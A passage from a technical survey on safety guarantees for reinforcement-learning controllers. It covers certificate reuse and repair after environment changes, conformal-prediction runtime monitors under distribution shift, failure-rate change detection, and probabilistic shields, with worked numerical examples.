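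To keep the full threshold of 0.88, *V* would have to be at least 1/0.12, or about 8.3, throughout room 2. The surviving threshold is 0.70, so the lowest value of *V* there is about 3.3. Subtracting the two risks separately would give only 0.88 − 0.30 = 0.58. The formula gives a higher threshold because *V* must rise past 3.3 before a run hits a wall, so the 30% risk already includes the runs that hit walls.

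The spill doesn't interfere with the trip, so the loss comes from the certificate. The true probability of success may still be above 0.88, but this certificate can't prove it.

The robot's full task is to get from room 0 to room 8 using several policies in turn. Its old route went through room 2, so that route's guarantee drops to zero. Lutz and colleagues recompute every policy's threshold and look for the route whose thresholds have the highest product. An ordinary shortest-path algorithm can do this if the length of each leg is the negative logarithm of its threshold. The new route goes through rooms 3, 4 and 7 and, without any retraining, has a guarantee of 0.88 · 0.84 · 0.75 · 0.62 ≈ 0.34.

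The method fails on the two slippery squares. The certificate for ρ = 0.95 equals 1 on the first square and 0.5 on the second. If the second square changes, *m* is 0.5 and no guarantee carries over. A better certificate would not help, because a robot that gets stuck on that square never reaches the goal.

### Savings in computation

Finding *m* exactly for a neural certificate takes a lot of computation. VeRecycle instead splits the region into small cells and computes a lower bound on the network's output in each one. The resulting threshold is always sound, though it may be lower than the one the exact *m* would give. An upper bound on *m* shows when using finer cells can't raise the threshold to the level the user wants.

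Lutz and colleagues tested nine trips between rooms with seven possible changed rooms, or 63 cases, with five random seeds each. They compared VeRecycle with the certification method of Badings and colleagues, which treated the changed room as unsafe:

| Method | Average time | Average threshold |
|---|---|---|
| VeRecycle | 0.33 s | 0.59 |
| Full check of VeRecycle's threshold | 9.2 s | 0.59 |
| Search starting from the old certificate | 192 s | 0.62 |
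| New certificate from scratch | 919 s | 0.51 |

VeRecycle was about 2,800 times faster than starting from scratch, and its thresholds were higher on average. The search that started from the old certificate found slightly higher thresholds than VeRecycle but took almost 600 times as long.

VeRecycle's guarantee weakens most when a certificate has low values in rooms that the robot does not need to visit. The certificate's conditions allow this as long as *V* falls on average in those rooms. Only two of the nine trips had certificates with high values everywhere outside the starting and target rooms. For the full route, VeRecycle's average guarantee was 0.38, compared with 0.42 for the search that started from the old certificates. When the changed room was next to the final one, the averages were 0.24 and 0.40.

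### Repairing a certificate

When too little survives, the engineers can change the certificate, but they then need to know something about the new dynamics. Suppose only the second square gets wet, so that a "fast" step there advances with probability 0.85, stays put with 0.10 and ends in a fall with 0.05. The old certificate fails on that square. Raising the square's value from 0.5 to 0.72 and lowering the value of the fallen state from 20 to 12.5 gives expected next values of

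0.90 · 0.72 + 0.08 · 1 + 0.02 · 12.5 = 0.978 on the first square and

0.85 · 0 + 0.10 · 0.72 + 0.05 · 12.5 = 0.697 on the second.

Both are below the current values of 1 and 0.72, so the repaired certificate proves a threshold of 1 − 1/12.5 = 0.92. The true probability is 0.924. The first square needs a new check even though its floor hasn't changed, because its expected next value includes the second square's new value.

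Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, automate repairs for deterministic systems when a new obstacle appears. They draw a box around the obstacle and keep the old policy and certificate outside it. Extra conditions at the boundary ensure that the certificate's value can't move from the safe range to the unsafe range when the system enters or leaves the box. Inside the box, the method tries three repairs, starting with the cheapest:

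1. Keep the policy and change only the last layer of the certificate network. The network's output is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, so the certificate's conditions are linear in these weights, and a linear program can search for suitable ones.
2. Adjust the policy as well.
3. Retrain both networks inside the box.

The tests added five obstacles, one after another, to each of four control tasks, and every repair succeeded. The first repair for a pendulum took 932 seconds, but later ones took about 85 seconds because they started from the previous repair. After five obstacles, the repaired policies earned 16.2% less reward on average than the originals.

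Lv and colleagues report that repair was 17.3 times faster on average than retraining everything, but this average covers only the three cases where full retraining finished within two hours. The speed-ups in those cases ranged from 3.5 to 26 times. The method also needs noise-free dynamics and an exact model of them. With noise, a step from near the boundary could end on either side, so the expected value would mix the two certificates.

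*Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) repairs a policy and its certificate without a model of the dynamics, though it too assumes a deterministic system. The method runs the policy, collects states where the certificate's conditions fail, and retrains the policy and certificate networks on them. For a delivery drone flying among 1,024 others, this raised the share of time spent in safe states from 93.99% to 99.13%, compared with 96.61% when retraining used only states where the drone was already unsafe. The repaired certificate still violated one of its conditions about 9% of the time, so it is not a valid proof, and the paper offers no guarantee for the repaired policy.

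Engineers can also reuse parts of an earlier check of the network itself. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) covers a fixed network whose permitted inputs or required properties change. Its method keeps combinations of cases that an earlier proof ruled out, and the paper gives conditions under which they remain ruled out. This suits a policy that stays the same while the requirements on it change.

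### A new environment from the same source

Some changes affect every state but are of a familiar kind, such as the different weather a drone meets each day. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, model each day as a finite MDP whose probabilities depend on the weather. The days are independent draws from one distribution. The engineers know neither this distribution nor the probabilities on any given day, but they can record flights. The method has three steps:

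1. Train a policy on one group of sampled environments.
2. Record runs in each of *N* other environments and build an interval MDP from them.
3. Compute the policy's worst-case probability of success in each interval MDP. The lowest of these *N* results is the guarantee.

The "scenario" argument then limits the risk ε that the next environment is worse than the guarantee. If all *N* results are true lower bounds, the next environment still meets the guarantee with probability at least δ^(1/*N*), even though the guarantee now comes from the samples themselves. This holds because the risk can exceed ε only if no sample came from the worst fraction ε of environments. For 300 environments and a permitted error δ of 0.01, ε is about 0.015.

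An interval MDP may fail to contain the true probabilities. Schnitzer and colleagues have 0.9999 confidence that each one does contain them, but the chance that at least one of 300 is wrong could be 3%, above the permitted 1%. They therefore allow for a few wrong models. If at most two are wrong, the guarantee can't be higher than the third-lowest true result, so the risk exceeds ε only if at most two samples came from the worst fraction ε of environments. This raises ε to about 0.028, close to the paper's figure of 0.027.

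The final claim for the drone is that, with 99% confidence, it has at least a 0.71 probability of reaching its target without a crash in at least 97.3% of new environments. The confidence level is below 100% because the data behind the claim could be unrepresentative. If the claim is true, a single flight in a random new environment succeeds with probability at least 0.973 · 0.71 ≈ 0.69.

The experiments used six benchmarks, with up to a million runs in each environment. Three of them measure the probability of success:

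| Task | Lowest true probability in the sample | Guarantee | Limit on risk | Share of 1,000 new environments below the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 0.711 | 0.710 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.595 | 0.590 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| Semi-autonomous vehicle | 0.785 | 0.777 | 0.027 | 0.004 |

Users can discard the worst results to get a higher guarantee at a higher risk. Discarding five raises the limit on the risk to 0.052, and discarding ten raises it to 0.075.

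A million flights in each of 300 environments is feasible only in a simulator, and the guarantee then covers the simulator's distribution of weather. Each environment also has to stay the same while engineers record its runs. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works directly from the results of observed runs, so it needs no interval MDPs and handles continuous states. Its guarantees stayed close to the observed safety when the test moved from a small grid world to a larger one, while those from interval MDPs became much more conservative. However, its method needs an assumption about how runs are scored that the method of Schnitzer and colleagues does not.

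### Slow change everywhere

VeRecycle requires the location of the change to be known but allows any change there, and its guarantee has no δ. Schnitzer and colleagues allow changes anywhere, but the source of environments must stay the same, and their guarantee covers only most environments. Neither premise holds for a floor that slowly wears down everywhere, because the wear isn't confined to a known location and the source of environments changes over time.

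Suppose the fall probability on both squares starts at 0.02 and rises by 0.0001 a day, while the probability of advancing drops by the same amount. For VeRecycle, the changed region is the whole floor, including the starting square, where *V* is at most 1. VeRecycle therefore can't certify a useful threshold after even one day of wear, although the true probability of success drops only from 0.9570 to 0.9568 that day.

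If the engineers treat days 0 to 299 as 300 sampled environments, the scenario argument would put the risk of an environment worse than the worst sampled one at 1.5% or less. The worst is day 299, with a success probability of 0.8945. But the bound doesn't hold, because the days are not independent draws from one distribution, and every day after day 299 is worse. The probability drops only slightly at first, to 0.8943 on day 300, but falls to 0.756 by day 1,000.

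The old certificate remains valid despite some wear, up to a fall probability of just under 0.023, so it proves that the 0.95 threshold is met through day 29. The threshold is actually met through day 32.

Engineers can also build in such a margin from the start. *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (2025) constructs barrier certificates that bound the probability of staying safe when the distribution of disturbances is uncertain. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026) adds a margin to a certificate for a simple quadrotor model so that the certificate also holds for the full nonlinear dynamics.

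A margin can be combined with VeRecycle's formula, because the formula's proof requires only that *V* still falls on average outside the changed region. If a warehouse floor wears slightly everywhere and a pipe bursts in one room, the margin covers the wear and the formula covers the wet room. Engineers still need to know a limit on the wear and which room is affected by the burst pipe.

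## Runtime monitoring: checking the guarantee while the system runs

A runtime monitor is a program that watches the running system and reports whether it meets, or will meet, the specification. Monitoring is useful because engineers can adapt an old proof to a wet floor or a blocked aisle only after someone notices the change. Even without a change, a guarantee of 0.99 allows one failure in a hundred runs on average, and the proof doesn't show in advance which runs will fail.

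The simplest monitors compare the run so far with the specification. As *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) describes, such a monitor returns "met" if every possible continuation would meet the specification, "violated" if none would, and no verdict otherwise. On the slippery floor, for example, it reports a fall after the robot has fallen.

A predictive monitor forecasts the rest of the run and can warn of a fall before it happens. Other monitors, such as the one by Kurečka and colleagues, test whether the model used in a proof still fits the data. These monitors can raise an alarm while every run is still succeeding, and they should not raise one when a robot falls by chance on an unchanged floor.

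### Scoring a run with signal temporal logic

A predictive monitor works best with a specification that gives a number, because the error in a forecast can then be measured. Signal temporal logic (STL) provides such numbers. An STL formula describes a single run of measured values, rather than the probability of a set of runs as in PCTL. It combines conditions such as *x* > −0.2 using "and", "or", "not" and operators with time limits. F ("eventually") and U ("until") work as in PCTL, but with a range of steps attached, so F[*a*,*b*] *A* requires *A* to hold at some step from *a* to *b*. G[*a*,*b*] *A* ("always") requires *A* to hold at every step in the range.

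One formula that Lindemann and colleagues use for a self-driving car requires that whenever the car strays too far from the centre of its lane, it returns close to the centre within five seconds and then stays there for at least five seconds.

The robustness of a formula measures by how much a run meets or violates it. For a single condition, it is the margin by which the condition holds, or a negative number if the condition fails. "And" and "always" take the smallest of the margins they combine, "or" and "eventually" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. If the result is positive, the run meets the formula.

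Take the cart on its track, which has to stay above −0.2 m and come within 0.1 m of the mark at 0 in four steps:

G[0,4] (*x* > −0.2) ∧ F[0,4] (|*x*| < 0.1).

Without gusts, a cart that starts at 0.8 moves to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. Its smallest margin from the end of the track is 0.25, and its largest margin for reaching the mark is 0.05. The robustness is the smaller of the two, so the cart meets the specification with 5 cm to spare.

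### Conformal prediction

Suppose that random gusts push the cart in either direction and the monitor has to predict the outcome after the first step. The forecast ignores the gusts, so its predicted robustness of 0.05 may be too high. Conformal prediction uses the errors of earlier forecasts to calculate a safety margin. Lindemann and colleagues apply it as follows:

1. Train a predictor, such as a recurrent neural network, on past runs.
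2. Take *K* further runs, called calibration runs. In each, forecast the rest of the run from the same moment, and subtract the actual robustness from the predicted one. The result is the run's score, which is positive if the forecast was too optimistic.
3. Choose a permitted error rate α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*K* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Call it *C*.
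4. In a new run, subtract *C* from the predicted robustness. If the result is positive, report that the run will meet the specification.

Suppose nine calibration runs of the cart have the scores −0.04, −0.03, −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.08.

| Permitted error rate α | Position | *C* | Lower bound on robustness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 8 | 0.03 | 0.02 | will be met |
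| 0.10 | 9 | 0.08 | −0.03 | none |
| 0.05 | 10 | infinite | none | none |

The method works because a new run from the same distribution is equally likely to have the lowest score of the ten, the second lowest, and so on. So its score is no higher than the eighth-lowest calibration score with probability at least 8/10. This is true however good the predictor is, although a poor predictor has large errors and so needs a large margin. For an error rate of 5%, the method needs at least 19 calibration runs.

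The error rate α is an average over random draws of both the calibration runs and the new run. For a given set of nine calibration runs, the share of new runs for which the bound holds typically differs from 80% by about 12 percentage points. With 500 calibration runs, it typically differs by less than two points.

The bound also limits wrong verdicts as a share of all runs, not as a share of the runs that the monitor declares safe. With α = 0.05, at most 5% of all runs can receive a wrong "will be met" verdict. If the monitor gives that verdict in only 10% of runs, up to half of those verdicts could be wrong.

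Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 metres for the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs and an error rate of 5%, the lower bound on robustness held in 96 of 100 test runs, and every run that the monitor classified as safe was safe. For a simulated car with 200 calibration runs, the bound held in 95 of 100 test runs under each of two controllers.

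A single bound on robustness does not show which part of a formula is at risk of being violated. Lindemann and colleagues therefore also offer a version that bounds each future state separately and computes the worst robustness within those bounds. This version divides the error rate among the steps, so an error rate of 5% over 200 steps leaves 0.025% for each and requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. They had too few runs of the car to use this version.

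### When the deployed system differs from the calibration runs

Calibration runs often come from a simulator, and the real system may behave differently. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) assumes a known limit ε on the distance between the distributions of calibration runs and real runs. The method allows several measures of distance. The simplest is total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probabilities under the two distributions.

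Suppose ε is 0.02 and the permitted error rate is 0.05. If a bound holds in 97% of simulated runs, it must hold in at least 97% − 2% = 95% of real ones. The monitor therefore uses the score that 97% of simulated runs stay below, instead of the one for 95%. With *K* calibration runs, a small correction raises the level to

(1 + 1/*K*)(1 − α + ε).

This level cannot exceed 100%, so a larger shift requires more calibration runs:

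| Shift ε | Share of simulated runs the bound must cover | Fewest calibration runs for α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 19 |
| 0.02 | 97% | 33 |
| 0.04 | 99% | 99 |
| 0.049 | 99.9% | 999 |
| 0.05 | 100% | no number is enough |

At a shift of 0.05, up to 5% of real runs could have errors larger than any the simulator produces. These runs would use up the whole permitted error rate, so the bound would have to hold in every simulated run, which no finite sample can ensure.

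Zhao and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated robot arm that picks up a box and carries it past a human inspector. They shifted the box's range of starting positions by one centimetre in each of two directions. The total variation distance between the original and shifted ranges is about 0.098, but the estimated distance between the scores was only 0.051 for one type of score and 0.076 across all types. The monitor needs only the smaller distance because it uses only the scores, and computing a score from a run cannot increase the distance.

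*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to swarms of drones. In the simulator, five drones fly past 14 obstacles, and one of them has to avoid the ground and the obstacles and reach its goal by step 120. The monitor makes its forecast at step 50. The calibration runs used a reference speed of 6, and the "deployed" runs used 5.9. This slowdown of less than 2% shifted the scores by an estimated 0.172.

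With 500 calibration runs and an error rate of 0.2, ordinary conformal prediction uses the 401st score and the robust version the 487th. Over 50 repetitions, the robust bound typically held in more than the required 80% of test runs. In a second task, where the drone also had to stay in contact with an observer on the ground, the ordinary bound held too rarely. Excluding the forecast, the calculation for each run took about 0.05 seconds with five drones and 0.09 seconds with ten, which is fast enough for many uses during flight.

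To estimate the shift, Zhao and colleagues computed the scores of 800 runs at the original speed and 500 at the lower speed. They smoothed each set into a continuous density and took half the area between the two curves. They did this for three types of score and used the largest result. The estimate has no confidence level, so the reliability of the final guarantee depends on the smoothing.

The procedure also requires runs from the deployed system. Engineers who have 500 such runs can calibrate on them directly and use the ordinary method. Zhao and colleagues say that they used the estimate to validate the method, and that in practice ε is often unknown and acts as a tuning parameter. A guarantee based on a guessed ε depends on that guess. The drone experiment also suggests that realistic values may be too large for safety work, since with a shift of 0.172 the method cannot guarantee an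 error rate of 17% or less.

### Small shifts over many steps

The limit ε applies to whole runs, whereas engineers are more likely to know how much a single step can change. Suppose that in every state the new probabilities of the next state differ from the old ones by at most *s* in total variation distance. We can then imagine the old and new systems running side by side, linked so that they take the same step with probability at least 1 − *s* for as long as they are in the same state. After *T* steps they still agree with probability at least (1 − *s*)ᵀ, so the shift over the whole run is at most

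1 − (1 − *s*)ᵀ.

For *s* = 0.001, this limit is 0.02 after 20 steps, just under 0.05 after 51 steps and 0.63 after 1,000. A monitor with a 5% error rate can therefore allow for such a shift over 51 steps at most. The true shift may be smaller, but it equals the limit if the changed probability goes to outcomes that never occurred before.

On the two-square floor, raising the fall probability from 0.02 to 0.05 produces a shift of 0.03 per step. The chance of a successful crossing drops from 0.957 to 0.894, so the shift over a whole crossing is at least 0.063. That is already too large for an error rate of 5%, even though most crossings take only two steps.

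### Adjusting the margin after every miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, need no limit on the shift. Their method watches whether its own bounds hold and changes the error rate it uses for the next one:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest bound failed and 0 if it held, α is the target error rate, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.00475, which widens the next margin. Each success raises it by 0.00025, so 19 successes cancel one miss.

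With these settings and a start at α₁ = 0.05, the share of misses over *T* predictions is guaranteed to differ from α by at most 191/*T*. The proof relies on αₜ never moving far outside the range from 0 to 1. When αₜ is below 0, the method uses an infinitely wide margin, which cannot miss, so αₜ rises. When αₜ is above 1, the method always misses, so αₜ falls. The adjustments therefore cannot accumulate in either direction, which keeps the share of misses close to α over many predictions. The bound holds however the environment changes, even if an opponent controls it.

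The miss rate can take a long time to settle. The method guarantees a miss rate of at most 24% over 1,000 predictions and at most 6.9% over 10,000.

A low average miss rate also doesn't guarantee that the bounds hold at any particular moment. If a robot spends 95% of its time on dry floors and 5% on wet ones, a monitor whose bounds always hold on dry floors and always fail on wet ones has a miss rate of 5%. After a pipe bursts, the misses cluster just when warnings matter most. If the bounds now need a margin as wide as the one for αₜ = 0.01, the method needs at least nine misses to reach it from αₜ = 0.05. A predictive monitor also can't check a forecast until the forecast period ends, and until then it keeps making predictions with the old margin.

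Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices, where a miss does little harm and outcomes arrive daily. During the 2008 financial crisis, a fixed margin failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae's shares, while the adaptive method's coverage over two-year periods stayed close to the 90% target.

Later work reduces these weaknesses without removing them. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the error over shorter periods without requiring the size of the shift in advance. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) also revises its earlier predictions, but its coverage guarantee still applies only over the long run.

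Strict control of the average miss rate forces unnecessary adjustments even when the environment never changes. An ideal monitor that misses independently with probability 0.05 has about 50,000 misses in a million predictions, and chance typically moves the total by about 218. The adaptive method with the settings above never lets the total differ from 50,000 by more than 191, so it has to widen or narrow its margins to make up for past luck. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that if the permitted error in the average shrinks no faster than 1/√*T*, one algorithm can satisfy the limit under any change and still be about as accurate as ordinary conformal prediction when nothing changes. Under a stricter limit, no algorithm can do both. The paper's algorithm follows ordinary conformal prediction and overrides it only when the running average is about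 to break the limit.

### Known differences and changing specifications

Sometimes the deployed system encounters the same kinds of situation as in calibration, but in different proportions. Engineers can correct for this covariate shift by reweighting the calibration runs. If 10% of the calibration runs were windy and 30% of the deployed runs are, each windy calibration run should count three times and each calm one 0.78 times.

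*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies such weights to STL formulas that classify complete runs. The method estimates each weight from a small set of deployment runs. A run gets a high weight if it has close neighbours among the deployment runs and only distant ones among the training runs. The coverage guarantee requires exact weights, but the method uses estimates and limits them to a fixed range.

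In that setting, a formula's verdict on a run doesn't depend on where the run comes from, so only the mix of runs can change. A predictive monitor receives only the first part of a run. If the floor gets wetter, the same first part leads to a different future, and reweighting old runs cannot correct for that.

Specifications can change too, for example when an operator gives a robot a new mission. Hoxha, Schön and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations*, calibrate once for a whole family of formulas. Their monitor uses camera images to estimate the robustness of a fixed list of basic formulas, such as "the car has kept its distance for the last ten steps". The family is every formula that joins these with "and" and "or".

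Suppose the lower bounds for two basic formulas are 0.5 and −0.1. Joining them with "and" takes the smaller bound, −0.1, and joining them with "or" takes the larger, 0.5. If the basic bounds are all correct, so are the combined ones, and the method doesn't have to divide the error rate among the formulas. Hoxha and colleagues also tested an alternative that estimates only the current value of each condition and builds up the history as the system runs. It gave tighter bounds over short periods, but the first method's bounds were up to four times tighter over long ones. Both methods reached the required coverage on recorded driving data from Waymo.

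These formulas refer only to the past, so the monitor reports what has happened and does not predict what will happen. The guarantee also assumes that new episodes come from the same source as the calibration episodes, so it covers a new specification in the same environment, but a change of environment would require recalibration.

### How many falls it takes to notice a change

A monitor can also test the model behind a proof by counting failures. Suppose the probability of falling on a "fast" step may have risen from 0.02 to 0.05. A likelihood ratio compares how well the two values fit the data. It starts at 1, and the monitor multiplies it by 0.05/0.02 = 2.5 after each fall and by 0.95/0.98 ≈ 0.969 after each step without one.

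While the floor is unchanged, the expected value of the ratio stays at 1. By the argument behind supermartingale certificates, the ratio then has at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of ever reaching 1,000, so the monitor can safely raise an alarm at that level. After the change, the logarithm of the ratio grows by an average of 0.0163 per step, so it takes about 420 steps and 21 falls to reach ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9.

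This calculation assumes that the test starts at the moment of the change. On an unchanged floor the logarithm drops by about 0.012 per step, so after 1,000 steps without a change the monitor would need roughly 750 extra steps to cancel the drop. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test avoids this delay by never letting the ratio fall below 1. But false alarms are then certain to occur eventually, and the user can choose only how often.

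| Test | False alarms on an unchanged floor | Average delay | Falls during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more falls in a block of 100 steps | one per 1,970 steps | 180 steps | 9 |
| CUSUM, low alarm level | one per 1,000 steps | 110 steps | 5 to 6 |
| CUSUM, high alarm level | one per million steps | 520 steps | 26 |
| Likelihood ratio started at the change | at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of ever having one | 420 steps | 21 |

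A rate of one false alarm per 1,000 steps allows fast detection, but a robot that takes 10,000 steps a day would stop needlessly ten times a day.

The number of accidents needed to detect a rise in risk depends on the proportional increase, so a very safe system will have about as many accidents as an unsafe one before the likelihood-ratio test detects that its risk has grown 2.5 times. If the fall probability rises from 0.0002 to 0.0005, for example, the test needs about 44,000 steps, which still include about 22 falls.

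Small changes take longest to detect, even when they break the guarantee. A rise in the fall probability from 0.02 to 0.025 lowers the chance of success to 0.946, which is below the threshold of 0.95. A likelihood ratio designed for this change would need about 11,700 steps and 290 falls to detect it.

The monitor should also test the weakest assumption under which the proof holds. The certificate for the two-square floor tolerates a fall probability of just under 0.023, so an alarm at 0.022 would be unnecessary. Comparing 0.05 with 0.023 instead of 0.02 increases the delay from 420 steps to about 570.

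### Earlier warning signals

If failures are serious, the monitor can track a signal that changes before the robot falls or that it can measure at every step. Examples are how often a predictive monitor's bounds fail and how far the wheels slip. The table shows results for the same test on three signals, with an alarm level of 1,000. The results assume one independent observation per step and a fall probability of 0.05 after the change.

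| Signal | Before the change | After the change | Average delay | Falls during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| falls | 2% of steps | 5% of steps | 420 steps | 21 |
| failed prediction bounds | 5% of predictions | 15% of predictions | 98 steps | 5 |
| wheel slip, standard deviation 0.5 cm | 1.0 cm on average | 1.5 cm on average | 14 steps | 0.7 |

With wheel slip, the monitor would often raise the alarm before the first fall, perhaps early enough for a shield to take over.

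The assumption of independence is optimistic, because forecasts that overlap in time tend to fail together, and a patch of oil makes the wheels slip for several steps in a row. Treating such observations as independent exaggerates the evidence and causes more false alarms than the calculation allows. The engineers can either use only forecasts that don't overlap, which slows detection, or include the dependence in the model.

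Indirect signals also need a known connection to the risk. New tyres might slip more without causing more falls, and a failing balance sensor could make the robot fall without extra slip. Monitoring several signals helps catch failures that one signal would miss, but the permitted false-alarm rate must then be split between the tests. With ten signals, keeping the total chance of a false alarm at 1 in 1,000 means raising each test's alarm level from 1,000 to 10,000, so each test takes about a third longer.

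## Shields: blocking actions that cannot be shown to be safe enough

A shield is a program that blocks or replaces actions it cannot show to be safe enough. A monitor, by contrast, can warn that a robot is about to fall but does not prevent the fall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) sets two requirements for shields. Every run must meet the safety specification, and the shield must interfere as little as possible, forbidding only actions that could endanger safety.

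A shield's proof covers the shield and a model of the environment, but not the policy's neural network, so engineers can retrain the policy without redoing the proof. They can also use the shield during training, while the policy is still poor.

Alshiekh and colleagues use a finite-state model that must allow everything the real environment can do. The model contains no probabilities and treats the environment as an opponent. An algorithm marks the unsafe states, then repeatedly marks every state from which the opponent can force the run into a marked state whatever the agent does, until it finds no more. The shield blocks any action that could lead to a marked state. It therefore intervenes while the agent can still avoid danger. For example, it makes a car heading for a cliff brake long before it reaches the edge.

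### Before or after the choice

A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice, or let the agent choose freely and replace the action if it is unsafe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, call these pre-shields and post-shields. A pre-shield requires a training algorithm that can choose from a restricted list. A post-shield works with any algorithm but may distort training, because when it replaces an action, the agent experiences the results of an action it did not choose.

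With either version, the agent may come to depend on the shield. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. Shielded agents did better during training, but in most experiments their final policies behaved less safely than policies trained without a shield. An agent that never experiences the consequences of a dangerous action has little reason to avoid it. Penalizing blocked actions did not solve the problem, and the researchers conclude that the shield has to stay on after training.

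### Allowing a limited risk

On the two-square floor, both "fast" and "slow" can end in a fall. A shield that demanded certainty would block both, and the robot could not move at all. A probabilistic shield accepts a small risk. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the following rule:

1. Score each action by the highest probability of staying safe that any policy can achieve after it. Allow the action if its score is at least 1 − θ.
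2. If no action qualifies, allow every action whose score is within κ of the best one.

Here θ is the permitted risk and κ is a tolerance. Step 2 ensures that the agent always has something to do.

Take θ = 0.02 and no time limit. The safest way to continue is always to go slowly, which succeeds with probability 0.984 from the second square and 0.967 from the first. On the second square, "fast" therefore scores 0.90 · 1 + 0.08 · 0.984 ≈ 0.979. The full set of scores is:

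| Square | Action | Score | At least 0.98? |
|---|---|---|---|
| second | fast | 0.979 | no |
| second | slow | 0.984 | yes |
| first | fast | 0.963 | no |
| first | slow | 0.967 | no |

On the second square, the shield blocks "fast" and allows "slow". On the first square neither action qualifies, so step 2 applies. The two scores differ by about 0.005, so the shield allows both actions if κ is 0.01, but only "slow" if κ is 0.004.

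Suppose κ is 0.01 and the policy always picks "fast". With the shield, the robot goes fast on the first square and slowly on the second. Which actions the shield blocks depends only on the current state, so model checking works on the shielded policy as it did on the bare one. The chance of success rises from 0.957 to (0.90/0.92) · (0.60/0.61) ≈ 0.962, but the risk of a fall is still 0.038, almost twice θ.

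### How permitted risks add up

In that example no shield could have kept the risk to 0.02, since the robot falls with probability 0.033 even under the safest policy. The rule can also exceed a limit that some policies meet. With θ = 0.035, it allows only "slow" on the first square, where the risks are 0.033 for "slow" and 0.037 for "fast". On the second square it allows both actions, with risks of 0.016 and 0.021. A robot that goes slowly on the first square and fast on the second has a total risk of 0.038, above the limit of 0.035.

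The score for "slow" on the first square assumed that the robot would keep going slowly. On the second square, the rule counts only future risk, so the robot may take the full permitted risk again, regardless of the risk it has already taken. Over a long run, the excess risk can grow very large, as with other per-step limits. In a corridor of 100 squares, each offering a perfectly safe step and one with a 0.035 probability of falling, the shield allows the risky step every time, and a robot that always takes it falls with probability 0.97.

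So θ does not limit the risk of a whole run. Brorholt and colleagues acknowledge that their rule does not account for past risk, and they accept this to keep the computation manageable.

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove that for any risk limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can prevent every violation without restricting any safe policy. A shield can do both when the permitted risk is zero.

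In their counterexample, chance sends an agent into a left or a right room, each with probability 0.5. Each room offers a safe action and one that is certain to cause a crash, and the permitted risk of a crash is 0.5. A policy that crashes in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but a policy that crashes in both has a risk of 1. When an agent in the left room proposes the dangerous action, whether the shield should allow it depends on what the agent would have done in the right room, which the shield cannot determine from the current run.

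### Keeping an account of past risk

Heck and colleagues therefore study shields that allow or block an action based on the run so far. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent would act as safely as possible wherever the current run has not gone. At each step, it computes how much riskier the chosen action is than the safest one and multiplies this by the probability of the run up to that point. It allows the agent's choices as long as the sum of these products does not exceed the risk limit minus the lowest attainable risk.

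With a limit of 0.035 on the two-square floor, the spare risk is about 0.0025. Going fast on the first square would add 0.0048, so the shield blocks it. If the robot goes slowly and advances at once, which has probability 0.60, going fast on the second square would add 0.60 · 0.0049 ≈ 0.0030. The shield blocks that too, although the memoryless rule allowed it.

However, the optimistic shield fails in the two-room example. The dangerous action adds 0.5 to the risk in either room, which is exactly the spare risk, so the shield allows it in both. A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous behaviour elsewhere and blocks the action in both rooms. It always keeps the risk within the limit, but in the experiments it was as restrictive as a shield that allows no avoidable risk.

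A better compromise is to decide before the run starts which risks to permit. The shield begins by allowing only the safest actions. An algorithm then goes through the agent's recorded choices one by one and permits each choice if the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. In the two rooms, the dangerous action that comes first in the records uses up the whole limit, so the shield blocks the other one.

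The shield can also gather these records while the agent is working, but it may update only between episodes. If it updated during an episode, it would allow the dangerous action in the left room in some episodes and in the right room in others, and the risk would again be 1.

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on models with up to 87,000 states. The table gives results for agents that ignore safety, in a battery-management task with a limit of 0.05 and a drone-delivery task with a limit of 0.2:

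| Shield | Battery: risk | Battery: choices allowed | Drone: risk | Drone: choices allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.479 | 100% | 0.240 | 100% |
| safest actions only | 0 | 77% | 0 | 21% |
| fixed allowance in each state | 0.479 | 100% | 0.240 | 100% |
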